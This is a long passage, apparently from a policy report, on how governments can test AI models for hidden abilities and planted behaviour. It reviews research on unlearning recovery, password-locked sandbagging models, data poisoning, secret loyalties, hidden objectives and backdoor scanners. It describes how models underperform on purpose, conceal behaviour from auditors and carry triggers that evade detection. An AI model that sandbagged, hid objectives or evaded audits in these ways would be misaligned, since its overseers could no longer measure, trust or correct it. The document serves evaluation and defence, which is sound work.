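E[p(1 − p)] is the average noise from drawing one random reply per request, and Var(p) is the variation in p between requests. Knowing the output probabilities removes only the noise.

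Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of giving a harmful reply to half of the requests and a 30 percent chance for the other half. If a tester samples one reply per request, the variance is 0.16, of which 0.15 comes from chance in the replies and 0.01 from differences between requests. A tester who reads the probabilities directly has only the 0.01, and so needs a sixteenth as many requests for the same precision. With 100 requests, this tester's typical error is one percentage point, while a tester who could only count replies would need 1,600 requests to match that.

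Calculating an answer's probability directly works best when a single token decides the outcome, as in a multiple-choice test. Testers can also calculate the probability of a particular long answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. But a model could express the same dangerous instructions in countless ways, and testers can't add up the probabilities of them all. An attack on a network involves thousands of choices and the network's response to each, so testers still have to run the whole attack to learn the result. More precise estimates for the requests in a test also don't help testers find requests they didn't think to include.

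### Knowledge that a text-only test misses

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how much testers can miss when they change only the text they give a model. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, and trained it further to try to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology, a process called unlearning. They used eight methods and saved eight versions of the model with each. Adding one version that other researchers had already published gave them 65 models.

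They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks. Five changed only the text that went into the model. The other six tampered with the model itself: two altered its embeddings or activations, one deleted some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it. The score was the percentage of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, on which guessing gives about 25 percent. These are the results for the original model and the best version from three of the methods:

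| Model | Before any attack | After the best text attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Fine-tuning restored most of the knowledge that Representation Rerouting appeared to have removed. A tester who could change only the input text would have concluded that the method worked almost perfectly, because the model scored near chance and the best of five attacks added only two points. The fine-tuning used at most 128 examples and 16 weight updates, and for six of the eight methods a single update raised the score by more than 25 points. Tamper Attack Resistance withstood fine-tuning best, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model often struggled to write fluently.

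The fine-tuning probably uncovered knowledge the models already had, rather than teaching them the answers. If it had taught them the answers, the test would have created the danger it was supposed to measure. But the first row of the table shows that tampering raised the original model's score by only one point, so the attacks can't have taught it much. The other models recovered towards the original's score and did not go meaningfully beyond it, as one would expect if the knowledge had been there all along.

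Che and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine versions of Llama that others had fine-tuned, eight of them to refuse harmful requests. Tampering defeated all the safety training, and fine-tuning again tended to work better than text prompts. These results matter most for models with published weights, because an attacker can do exactly what the testers did.

### Can tampering predict attacks that nobody has invented?

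Che and colleagues argue that testing what happens when someone alters a model's weights is useful even if attackers will only be able to send it text. Engineers design a building to hold several times its expected load, and similarly, a model that withstands fine-tuning should also withstand text attacks that nobody has thought of yet. On this view, the score after fine-tuning is a cautious estimate of the worst that any prompt could draw out.

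To test this, the researchers treated the five text attacks as stand-ins for future ones. The better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models. UK AISI then supplied a private attack as a harder test. Among the authors, only those affiliated with the institute knew its details. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the private attack on 60 of the 65 models.

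So the estimate was cautious in most cases, but it is not an upper bound, because it did not hold for five of the 65 models under an attack that most of the researchers had not seen. The result also does not show that the estimate will hold for 92 percent of future attacks. It comes from only one new attack, and the 65 models are far from independent trials, since all descend from the same small model and most are successive versions made with the same eight methods.

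There is also no mathematical guarantee that the estimate will always hold, because a few small updates to the weights and an ingenious prompt can change a model's behaviour in different ways. Testers could make the estimate safer by fine-tuning for longer, but enough training on good examples will give a model abilities it never had. The test would then measure what someone could build from the model, which matters if its weights will be public but overstates the danger if users can only send it prompts.

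Tampering results improved prediction modestly. When the researchers predicted the worst text attack on a model from the success of four attacks, the correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.77 with text attacks alone and 0.83 with tampering attacks included. A sensible tester would use the fine-tuned score as an estimate for planning and leave a margin above it. For a hosted model, they would also have to test the input and output filters separately, since fine-tuning doesn't test whether those filters would block the attack.

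### When the model underperforms on purpose

Unlearning weakens a model in a way that its developer intends and testers know about. Sandbagging is harder to deal with because testers do not know whether there is any hidden ability to recover. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest between two teams at UK AISI and its partners. The red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, performed below their real ability unless the input contained a secret password. The other three did not sandbag, although two had odd habits, such as switching languages while reasoning. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

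Researchers use such password-locked models because they can measure the model's full ability with the password, then see how much of it a tester recovers without the password. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) had used them to study whether testers could draw out hidden abilities. Taylor and colleagues added the harmless models so that the blue team would lose if it suspected every model.

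In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and look at activations, but it could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It was suspicious of all three harmless models and said it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was sandbagging. One of the harmless models, Yew, was a copy of a small model that the team already had and knew to be harmless, with added layers that did nothing.

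Prompting misled the team most. It tried many instructions on each model, expecting that any that worked would improve a sandbagging model far more than an honest one. But honest models also improved, sometimes after irrelevant text such as Bible verses, and some improved more than Cedar, which was sandbagging. Reading transcripts was little better, because Cedar's mistakes looked just like those of a weaker model. Black-box methods had done better in a practice round with simpler models, where the team caught one of two sandbaggers from transcripts alone and flagged no harmless models.

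For the second phase, the blue team received another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. It trained a model on a correct solution to one task from a test, then measured the model's score on the whole test. Cedar improved sharply on test after test, and the team's confidence that it was sandbagging rose from 25 to 96 percent. But the team still judged only two of the five models correctly. It ran out of time to try the method on Yew or on the hacking test, the only one on which Oak was sandbagging. When the researchers later tried it on the hacking test, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

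Better-organised testers might therefore have caught both sandbagging models, but they would probably still have wrongly flagged a harmless one. Training on a single example raised one harmless model's score on a science test by 10 points. Most models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses, because the computer opponent always played the same moves and the example showed how to beat it.

Detecting sandbagging was harder than removing it. Fine-tuning on a single correct example brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models, whether or not anyone could tell they had been hiding it. Capability testers mainly need to know what a model can do at its best, so they can fine-tune every model before measuring it, as Taylor and colleagues recommend to developers for now.

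Testing a helpful-only model, which is trained not to refuse, does not rule out sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. When Taylor and colleagues trained sandbagging models not to refuse, their performance did not improve at all. A developer could therefore provide a helpful-only model in good faith, and testers could still get a score that was much too low.

These results come from only ten models, counting the practice round, and one blue team. The red team trained the models to underperform, as a dishonest developer might. A model that sandbagged without being trained to might reveal this in its written reasoning, which would make it easier to catch, or it might resist fine-tuning in ways that a password-locked model does not.

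### Fine-tuning or a look inside?

Much of the extra evidence in both experiments came from fine-tuning, and testers can fine-tune a model without seeing its internals. They upload examples, the developer's servers train a copy, and the testers query the copy.

Looking inside the models helped, but less. The blue team trained probes, simple classifiers that look for patterns in a model's activations, to distinguish honest statements from dishonest ones. The probes gave high readings on Cedar across many tests and were arguably the best method of the first phase, but they also reacted to harmless quirks such as double negatives. The team could not tell how far to trust them, so it mostly ignored them and got Cedar wrong. Probes might be more useful to a team that had time to check which words trigger them.

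In Che and colleagues' experiment, attacks on the activations predicted how well text attacks would work, but fine-tuning recovered more knowledge. Only two of the five text attacks work with strictly black-box access: a prompt written by a person and an automated method that repeatedly rewrites prompts. Two others use gradients to choose their words, and the fifth uses the model's output probabilities. The real gap between black-box testing and fine-tuning may therefore be wider than the table shows.

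Fine-tuning is limited in practice by the need for correct examples. The blue team took its examples from Claude Opus 4, a stronger model. Testers examining the world's most capable model have no stronger one to copy, so they would need an expert to write out a solution. That is manageable for a science question but laborious for a 32-step attack on a network.

Demonstrations from a different task may not be enough to recover a hidden ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that a few good demonstrations often recovered hidden abilities, even when they covered a narrow range of tasks. Taylor and colleagues found the same for Cedar, which sandbagged on almost everything, but not for a model that sandbagged selectively. Testers who have no demonstrations but can judge answers can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers,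 though this was somewhat less reliable in the 2024 experiments.

Access to a model's internals could help testers recover a hidden ability when they have no demonstrations of it. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a method that needs neither demonstrations nor a password. The method compares the model's internal activity when the model answers normally with its activity when the tester has written the first words of the answer, which by itself recovers part of the hidden ability. It uses the differences to identify particular attention heads, the components that mix information between tokens, and then intervenes on them. This requires white-box access because the tester must see the heads and change what they do.

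The models in the experiments by Che and by Taylor and their colleagues were much weaker than Mythos Preview or GPT-6.2 Astra, so the experiments are better evidence that fine-tuning beats prompting than of how much ability a black-box test would miss in a frontier model. They still suggest that a tester with limited bargaining power who wants to measure a capability should ask to fine-tune the model on their own examples before asking to see its activations, provided that they have good examples and enough time to use them. Fine-tuning is much less useful against a backdoor, because a tester who does not know the hidden behaviour cannot write an example of it.

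## Can tests find behaviour that someone has hidden in a model?

A tester looking for a backdoor knows neither the behaviour nor its trigger, and someone has deliberately hidden both. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a hypothetical attack set in 2028. Chinese intelligence officers break into an American AI company, learn how it filters its training data, and fill public code repositories with poisoned examples that the filters will miss. The company's next coding model leaves subtle flaws in software, but only in American projects. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies use it for nine months before anyone finds out.

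Banerjee and Aarne sort hidden behaviour into three grades:

- A model with a systematic political bias slants its answers whenever a sensitive subject comes up, for example towards the Chinese Communist Party.
- A model with a basic backdoor needs a trigger, which might be a random string, an ordinary phrase or a clue about where the model is running.
- A model with a secret loyalty works for somebody's interests in many different situations, needs no trigger, and adapts its behaviour to avoid detection.

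Queries can expose the first grade, because a tester who asks enough political questions will see the slant. Banerjee and Aarne think queries are unlikely to expose the other two. They consider secret loyalty the worst long-term threat, although they judged that models at the time could not yet scheme on anyone's behalf.

They consider states the most likely attackers, followed by insiders and terrorist groups. An outsider can put poisoned text on the public web but cannot control whether a developer collects it or a filter removes it. One such attack worked in 2025, when a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that later let users get past the safety training of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. An insider can study the filters and then poison the smaller, private datasets that developers use late in training. An attacker with access to the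 company's servers could also replace the finished weights with a poisoned copy.

### Why triggers defeat sampling

Suppose the trigger is a fixed sequence of three tokens and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. There are 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, possible sequences. A tester who tries a million of them at random has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding the trigger. At 1,000 requests an hour, trying every possible sequence would take more than 100 million years.

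Testers can do somewhat better than this. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that a trigger's position in the prompt made little difference, so a tester could pack nearly a thousand sequences into one prompt of 1,000 tokens. The search would still take more than 100,000 years. In the same experiments, words other than the planted trigger could also set off the backdoor. If a thousand other sequences worked as well as the original, a million random tries would have a one-in-a-million chance of success. But attackers can train a model to ignore sequences that resemble the trigger, or to require two triggers at once. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a backdoor that needs both an American codebase and the name of a particular company, a combination that would probably never appear in a laboratory test.

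The 3/n bound from the previous section is no help here, because the attacker's prompts are not random.

A sensible tester would guess at likely triggers, such as the names of ministries, weapons or defence contractors. Even a correct guess may not reveal the behaviour if it is subtle. Suppose a coding model normally leaves a security flaw in 5 percent of its programs, but in 7 percent when the prompt names a certain ministry. A tester would need about 2,200 programs with the name and 2,200 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Repeating the comparison for a thousand possible names would take millions of programs, and some names would look suspicious by chance.

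### How few poisoned documents it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of a model's training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each containing ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

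Using 250 poisoned documents worked for every size of model, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Using 100 was too few. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training tokens. Similarly, when the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model to comply with harmful requests only if a trigger was present, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

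These experiments show that poisoning a large model may need no more documents than poisoning a small one, but not that 250 web pages would compromise a finished commercial product. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn, and frontier models have far more than 13 billion weights. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from early training survives the safety training that follows. Hubinger and colleagues found in their 2024 work on "sleeper agents" that backdoors can survive safety training, but they planted theirs after the first stage of training. An insider who can add poisoned examples at the end of training avoids the risk that later training will weaken or remove the backdoor.

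### A loyalty that queries missed

More complicated behaviour takes more effort to plant, but it can be just as hard to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of the Chinese model Qwen 2.5 to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit that politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The training took about 60,000 conversations, while a simple backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase needed fewer than 1,000 examples.

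The models showed the loyalty in about 70 percent of the conversations meant to bring it out, and in at most 1 percent of similar conversations about other politicians. Lamerton and Roger then tried to find the loyalty with five black-box techniques, such as asking the model directly or writing the first words of the model's answer. They varied how much the auditor knew, from only that models can have hidden objectives to a full description of this loyalty.

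When auditors did not know the politician's name, the five techniques produced no sign of the loyalty in 3,150 replies across seven models, including replies to auditors who knew what kind of user would set it off. When the auditors knew the name, the best technique worked only 17 percent of the time. Petri, an automated auditor that holds long conversations with a model, also could not distinguish the loyal models from normal ones when it was not given the name.

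An auditor could test each possible beneficiary under each possible condition. With 100 beneficiaries, 50 conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, that would take 100,000 conversations. The auditor would also need to run the same conversations on an untampered model for comparison, because the smallest Qwen model sometimes appeared loyal without any special training.

The queries may have failed partly because the loyalty was fragile. Even with full information about the loyalty, Petri brought it out in only 40 to 50 percent of conversations with the three main models. However, an attacker might accept a backdoor that works half the time. This loyalty also depended on a narrow condition, so it was simpler than the scheming that worries Banerjee and Aarne most. Lamerton and Roger's experiment shows how badly queries can fail, but they did not try any white-box methods, so it does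 not show that those would succeed.

### Do testers with more access find more?

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested directly whether investigators could find behaviour hidden in a model. They trained a model to exploit the flaws of a reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams with different access to the model then investigated it without knowing its hidden objective. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Lamerton and Roger add that methods for interpreting the model's activations could recover the objective, but asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

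That result is encouraging for white-box testing, but a contest with four teams and one model provides limited evidence. Teams differ in skill as well as access, and nobody can repeat the contest with the same people once they know the answer.

AuditBench, the benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues, replaces the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh every time. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or opposing AI regulation. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. They then trained all the models not to confess, using two methods of different strength.

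The investigator, a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent, could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later used the same benchmark to test a new white-box tool. The table's last two rows come from that paper's comparison, and the others come from Sheshadri and colleagues.

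| Extra tool given to the investigator | Access it needs | Runs with a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| None, only ordinary chat | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a second AI writing many openings | Black-box | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's side of the conversation, with a second AI varying the set-up | Black-box | 53.2% |
| The first words of the model's reply, with a second AI writing many versions | Black-box | 51.6% |
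| Changing activations to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |
| Best of the earlier white-box tools | White-box | 44% |
| Introspection adapter | White-box | 59% |

On this benchmark, the original white-box tools did not outperform good black-box ones. They helped a little on the easiest models, where the average success rate rose from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training against confession, the investigator did slightly worse with them. Models made artificially "honest" often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these false admissions.

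The tools often produced useful evidence that the agent failed to use. One model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into patterns that people can label, found patterns connected with competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A stronger agent or a human specialist might have understood the clue, so the benchmark probably underestimates how much white-box tools can help an expert.

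There are also reasons to discount the black-box scores. The best-scoring tool asks a model to continue raw text, and it did best on models that had learned their secret from documents, succeeding in over 80 percent of runs. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and been trained more strongly against confessing, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. These tools also need more access than the term "black-box" suggests. A tester who has only the developer's chat page cannot remove the chat format or write the start of a reply, so testers who want to use these tools must ask for an interface that allows both.

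An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe what it has learned. Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model to have known behaviours, then trained one adapter to make every copy report its own. The adapter also makes new copies answer questions about themselves more truthfully. It scored 59 percent, only one point above the 58.0 percent that Sheshadri and colleagues reported for the best black-box tool. Shenoy and colleagues reported 53 percent for the next-best method, which would make the lead six points.

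The adapter did better on some other tests. A rebuilt version of the model from the four-team contest reported 16 of its 52 trained habits with the adapter and two without it. But it never reported its main hidden goal, which was to get high ratings from the reward model. The adapter also works best on behaviour added after the version used to train it. In tests on two behaviours, the reporting rate was 22 to 26 percent when the behaviour was new and 8 to 10 percent when it had been there from the start. This seriously limits the adapter's use for a government that receives a finished model and has no clean earlier version.

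*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) raises a different doubt about the benchmark, because only seven of the 13 AuditBench models it screened clearly showed the behaviour they were supposed to have. The screening used the smaller Qwen3-14B for comparison. The paper's method, which fine-tunes a limited number of weights, worked on all seven. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all the Llama models behind their main results showed their intended behaviour more than the untrained model did, so the problem may be worse in the smaller versions.

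Most importantly, AuditBench mostly tests behaviour that an ordinary conversation can bring out. Its "secret loyalty" is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, which Banerjee and Aarne would put in the first grade, as political bias. The benchmark is good evidence that spending money on better prompting can work as well as using white-box tools for that kind of behaviour. It provides little evidence about a backdoor that stays inactive until someone types a secret phrase.

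### Searching the weights for a trigger

White-box access matters more for finding triggers because testers no longer have to guess blindly. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, funded work on this problem from 2020 under a programme called TrojAI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is quick and works best on small models when testers have other models to compare them with, but it is much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion starts from suspicious behaviour and works backwards to an input that would cause it. This takes much more computing, but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests.

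Neither approach solved the problem for large language models. Reese and colleagues call securing these models an unsolved challenge, because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. They also found "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses that a model picks up by itself from misleading patterns in its data. A tester who finds a strange trigger therefore cannot assume someone planted it. Removing a trojan can reduce the danger, but defenders cannot be sure they have removed all of it.

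Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduced a scanner for open-weight models. A poisoned model has often memorised some of the examples that poisoned it, so the scanner gets the model to produce memorised text, picks out recurring fragments, and checks whether each one disturbs the model's attention and output probabilities as a trigger would. It found 36 of 41 poisoned models with a fixed harmful output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21 percent. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the scanner does not work on proprietary models.

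The scanner also depends on the trigger being a piece of text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was a way of talking, an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers sampled 512 texts from the model without a prompt, as the scanner's method requires. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

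Other white-box methods have given excellent results on models built to test them. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors it tested, using the weights and without running the models. These models were tiny by current standards, and the method became less reliable when the attacker trained against it. Probes on activations have also detected when a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave, scoring above 99 percent on a measure where guessing scores 50. Such a probe works only if the trigger appears in an input, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for finding the trigger before release.

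*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares methods across many kinds of attack, including a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some methods could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. A flag would still be useful, because a government could refuse a suspicious model without knowing the trigger, provided the test did not flag too many clean models.

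### What cryptography rules out

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, if standard assumptions in cryptography hold, some backdoors are undetectable to any tester with a realistic amount of computing power, even one with better tools. Their proofs concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, rather than language models.

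In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits, such as the last digits of the amount requested. It can do this with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company makes the model change its decision if the unimportant digits contain a valid signature for the rest of the application. Otherwise the model gives its normal answer.

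The bank would have to forge a signature to find an application that reveals the backdoor. The proof therefore applies to black-box testing of any classifier, assuming nobody can forge the signatures. It holds whether testers search cleverly or at random, even if they can query the clean and backdoored versions side by side. Further training may not remove the backdoor either, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to make it survive.

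This proof does not guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from someone who can read the model. Goldwasser and colleagues have a separate, much narrower result for white-box testing. It covers two simple methods that build a model from randomly chosen features: random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. The attacker uses the normal training procedure and data, and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from one trained without tampering, even with access to all the weights and training data. For the first method, the proof assumes that certain lattice problems, which also underlie some modern encryption, are hard to solve. For the second, it assumes that finding a hidden pattern in random data is hard.

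Developers do not train large language models in either of these ways, so the result does not rule out useful white-box inspection of them. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to any training method, but only if the developer then obfuscates the model, which means rewriting it to hide how it works without changing what it does. The proof needs the stronger assumption that a very powerful form of obfuscation exists. A government could avoid this danger by refusing obfuscated models.

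*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a theoretical result that favours defenders when attackers can influence a model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. For such an attack to work, the model must learn the rule that decides what counts as a trigger during training. A defender with white-box access and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used can therefore learn the rule in the same way. Consistent with this, in experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the rules that were too hard to reconstruct were also too hard to plant.

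Before release, however, testers usually have no examples of the trigger, and Kaneko's result does not help them discover that a backdoor exists. It is more useful after an incident, when investigators can collect examples. The result also does not cover insiders who alter the weights directly or control the randomness of training. The theory therefore gives a government more reason to fear a dishonest developer than someone who can only poison public data.

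### What training records and data audits add

When inspecting a model is not enough, a government can ask how the developer made it. The simplest check detects whether someone has swapped the weights. For each saved version of the model, the developer calculates and signs a hash, a short code that changes if any weight changes. Testers can then confirm that the model in use is the one they examined. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing hashes and keeping records of who approved each version. A matching hash shows only that nobody has changed the model since the developer signed the hash, so it can't reveal earlier poisoning.

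Auditors need the training data to find a hidden loyalty in a model. Lamerton and Roger had a small AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read random samples of 100 training conversations and rate how worrying each conversation was. When 12.5 percent of the data was poisoned, five of the seven highest-rated conversations came from the poisoned set. When 3.125 percent was poisoned, one of the three highest-rated conversations did. These numbers are small, but the auditor did not need to know who the model was loyal to. Reading the data also worked where thousands of queries to the model had failed.

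The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used would be much harder to find. If all the documents in their largest dataset were about the same length, fewer than two in a million would be poisoned. A random sample of 100 documents would include a poisoned one in about one of every 6,000 audits. To have a 95 percent chance of including at least one, auditors would need to read almost 2 million documents. An AI model could read that many, but if it wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand, it would raise nearly 2,000 false alarms and about three real ones.

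Filtering all the data has a similar problem. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if a filter caught 99.9 percent of poisoned documents, an attacker would need to plant 250,000 documents instead of 250. That would still be only 0.00029 percent of the data for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. The calculation assumes that 250 documents are enough to poison a model hundreds of times larger than any that Souly and colleagues tested. If the assumption is right, a very good filter makes poisoning harder but not impractical for a state.

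Some poisoned data also looks harmless. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer. An AI judge failed to pick out its poisoned examples even after being told exactly how the attack worked. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a dataset that is harmless by itself can become dangerous when combined with other data. They trained a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy instructed to answer only in German. Every request for a list mentioned the name Michael. The trained model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists from requests that did not mention Michael, the model answered in German 72 percent of the time when the name appeared, and never when it did not.

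A possible explanation is that the model could not tell from the first dataset whether the German went with the name or with the task, since the two always appeared together. The clean lists would have let it distinguish them. The same happened with a more harmful trait, though less strongly. Adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers under a particular instruction from 6.7 to 15.7 percent. An auditor who tested each dataset separately could therefore approve both and miss the backdoor they create together. Auditors need to know the final mixture and, ideally, to train a small model on it.

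Even a perfect check of the training data would not reveal the white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, because the attacker in their proof does not change the data. They suggest that the customer supply the random numbers for training, or that the developer prove it chose them fairly and followed the agreed procedure. Such proofs currently take far more computing than the training itself. An option that needs less computing is for the developer to record the random seeds, the data and its order, and regular snapshots of the weights, so that an auditor can repeat parts of the training and compare the results. However, large training runs do not repeat exactly, and saving everything at every step would require enormous storage.

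Whether testers can use any of these checks depends on the developer. Even the deepest access level proposed by Charnock and colleagues provides a breakdown of the training data, which shows an auditor what kinds of text were used but does not allow a search for poisoned documents. An agency that downloads a foreign open-weight model usually gets even less. It can run any white-box test on the weights but cannot check the data used to train them.

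## How does the way a model is released change the test it needs?

An attacker who downloads an open-weight model has the same white-box access as a government agency that downloads it for testing. Customers of a hosted service can only send prompts, and the developer can monitor their use. The release route therefore affects what an attacker can do, which safeguards apply and whether the developer can withdraw the model. The last column of this table applies the principle that testers should have at least as much access as the attacker they are concerned about.

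| Release route | What an attacker can do | Safeguards that remain | Can the developer withdraw access? | Minimum access for testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Send prompts, if necessary from many accounts | All | Yes | Black-box, with safeguards on |
| Early access for partners | Send prompts to a newer or less restricted version, through a careless or dishonest partner | Partner checks, logs and some filters | Yes, unless partners hold the weights | Black-box, on the partners' version |
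| Customer fine-tuning | Also retrain the model on chosen examples | Filters and monitoring, but perhaps not refusals | Yes | Grey-box, with the customers' fine-tuning tools |
| Theft of the weights | Run and alter the model in secret | Only refusal training, until the thief removes it | No | White-box |
| Published weights | Run and alter the model openly, and share altered copies | Only refusal training, until somebody removes it | No | White-box |

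These minimums apply to tests of what an attacker could do with the model. A search for backdoors benefits from white-box access however the model is released, because someone may have planted a backdoor long before release.

### When the developer keeps the weights

On a hosted service, the developer can tighten a filter for all users at once or shut the model down. Testers can evaluate the safeguards by prompting the model, but they also need a helpful-only version (one trained not to refuse) to learn how much safety depends on those safeguards. If even that version cannot do the dangerous task, the filter's failures matter much less.

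Early access adds the risk that an attacker will reach the model through a partner. Suppose a developer gives a strong hacking model to 50 organisations, each with a 1 percent chance of letting an intruder use it. If the risks are independent, there is a 39 percent chance that at least one of them does. Testers should therefore examine the partners' version, which may have looser filters than the public one so that partners can do defensive work. But testers may not know who the partners will be. Under the American framework, it is unclear who will count as a trusted partner and whether foreign governments can qualify, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

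Giving partners the weights creates a larger problem because the weights can leak. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) identifies one leading model, and perhaps a second, that leaked permanently: Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. Both companies had already shared their model with selected outsiders. A developer that gives partners the weights should plan its tests as if those weights might leak.

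When customers fine-tune a model, the developer still holds the weights and can screen the examples they upload, but harmless examples can also weaken safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its processing of a dangerous subject (listed as Representation Rerouting in the table of Che and colleagues' results). Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly made it ineffective, and a filter for dangerous uploads would not have flagged that text. Testers should fine-tune the model through the customers' own interface, once with harmful examples and once with harmless ones, and then repeat the safeguard tests.

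### When someone steals the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids most of the cost of building the model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. The thief also needs the model's architecture, but could perhaps work it out from the structure of the weights. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, which gives the developer a better chance of noticing or blocking the copying.

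RAND sets out five security levels, each matched to a class of attacker. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professionals who make a moderate effort. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and insiders. Level 4 should stop standard operations by the most capable state agencies, and level 5 should stop their highest-priority operations.

These levels help determine whether a closed model needs the same tests as an open one. A developer at level 3 that is worried only about criminals can reasonably concentrate on testing its hosted service. If it is also worried about foreign spies, it should assume they can get the weights and test the model as if it were open.

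Outside testers cannot assume that a developer has reached any particular level of security. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, predicts that security will be uneven across the industry if companies regulate themselves. It compares four approaches and gives its highest security rating only to standards that a government enforces. A tester who plans to skip white-box testing on the grounds that the weights are secure should ask for evidence, such as the results of an independent attempt to break in.

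The right level of security depends partly on how dangerous the model is, which nobody knows before testing it. RAND suggests that strict measures could apply by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed yet. The developer could relax them after a reassuring result. After a worrying one, it could still release the model as a hosted service and spend more on guarding the weights, an option that the publisher of an open model does not have.

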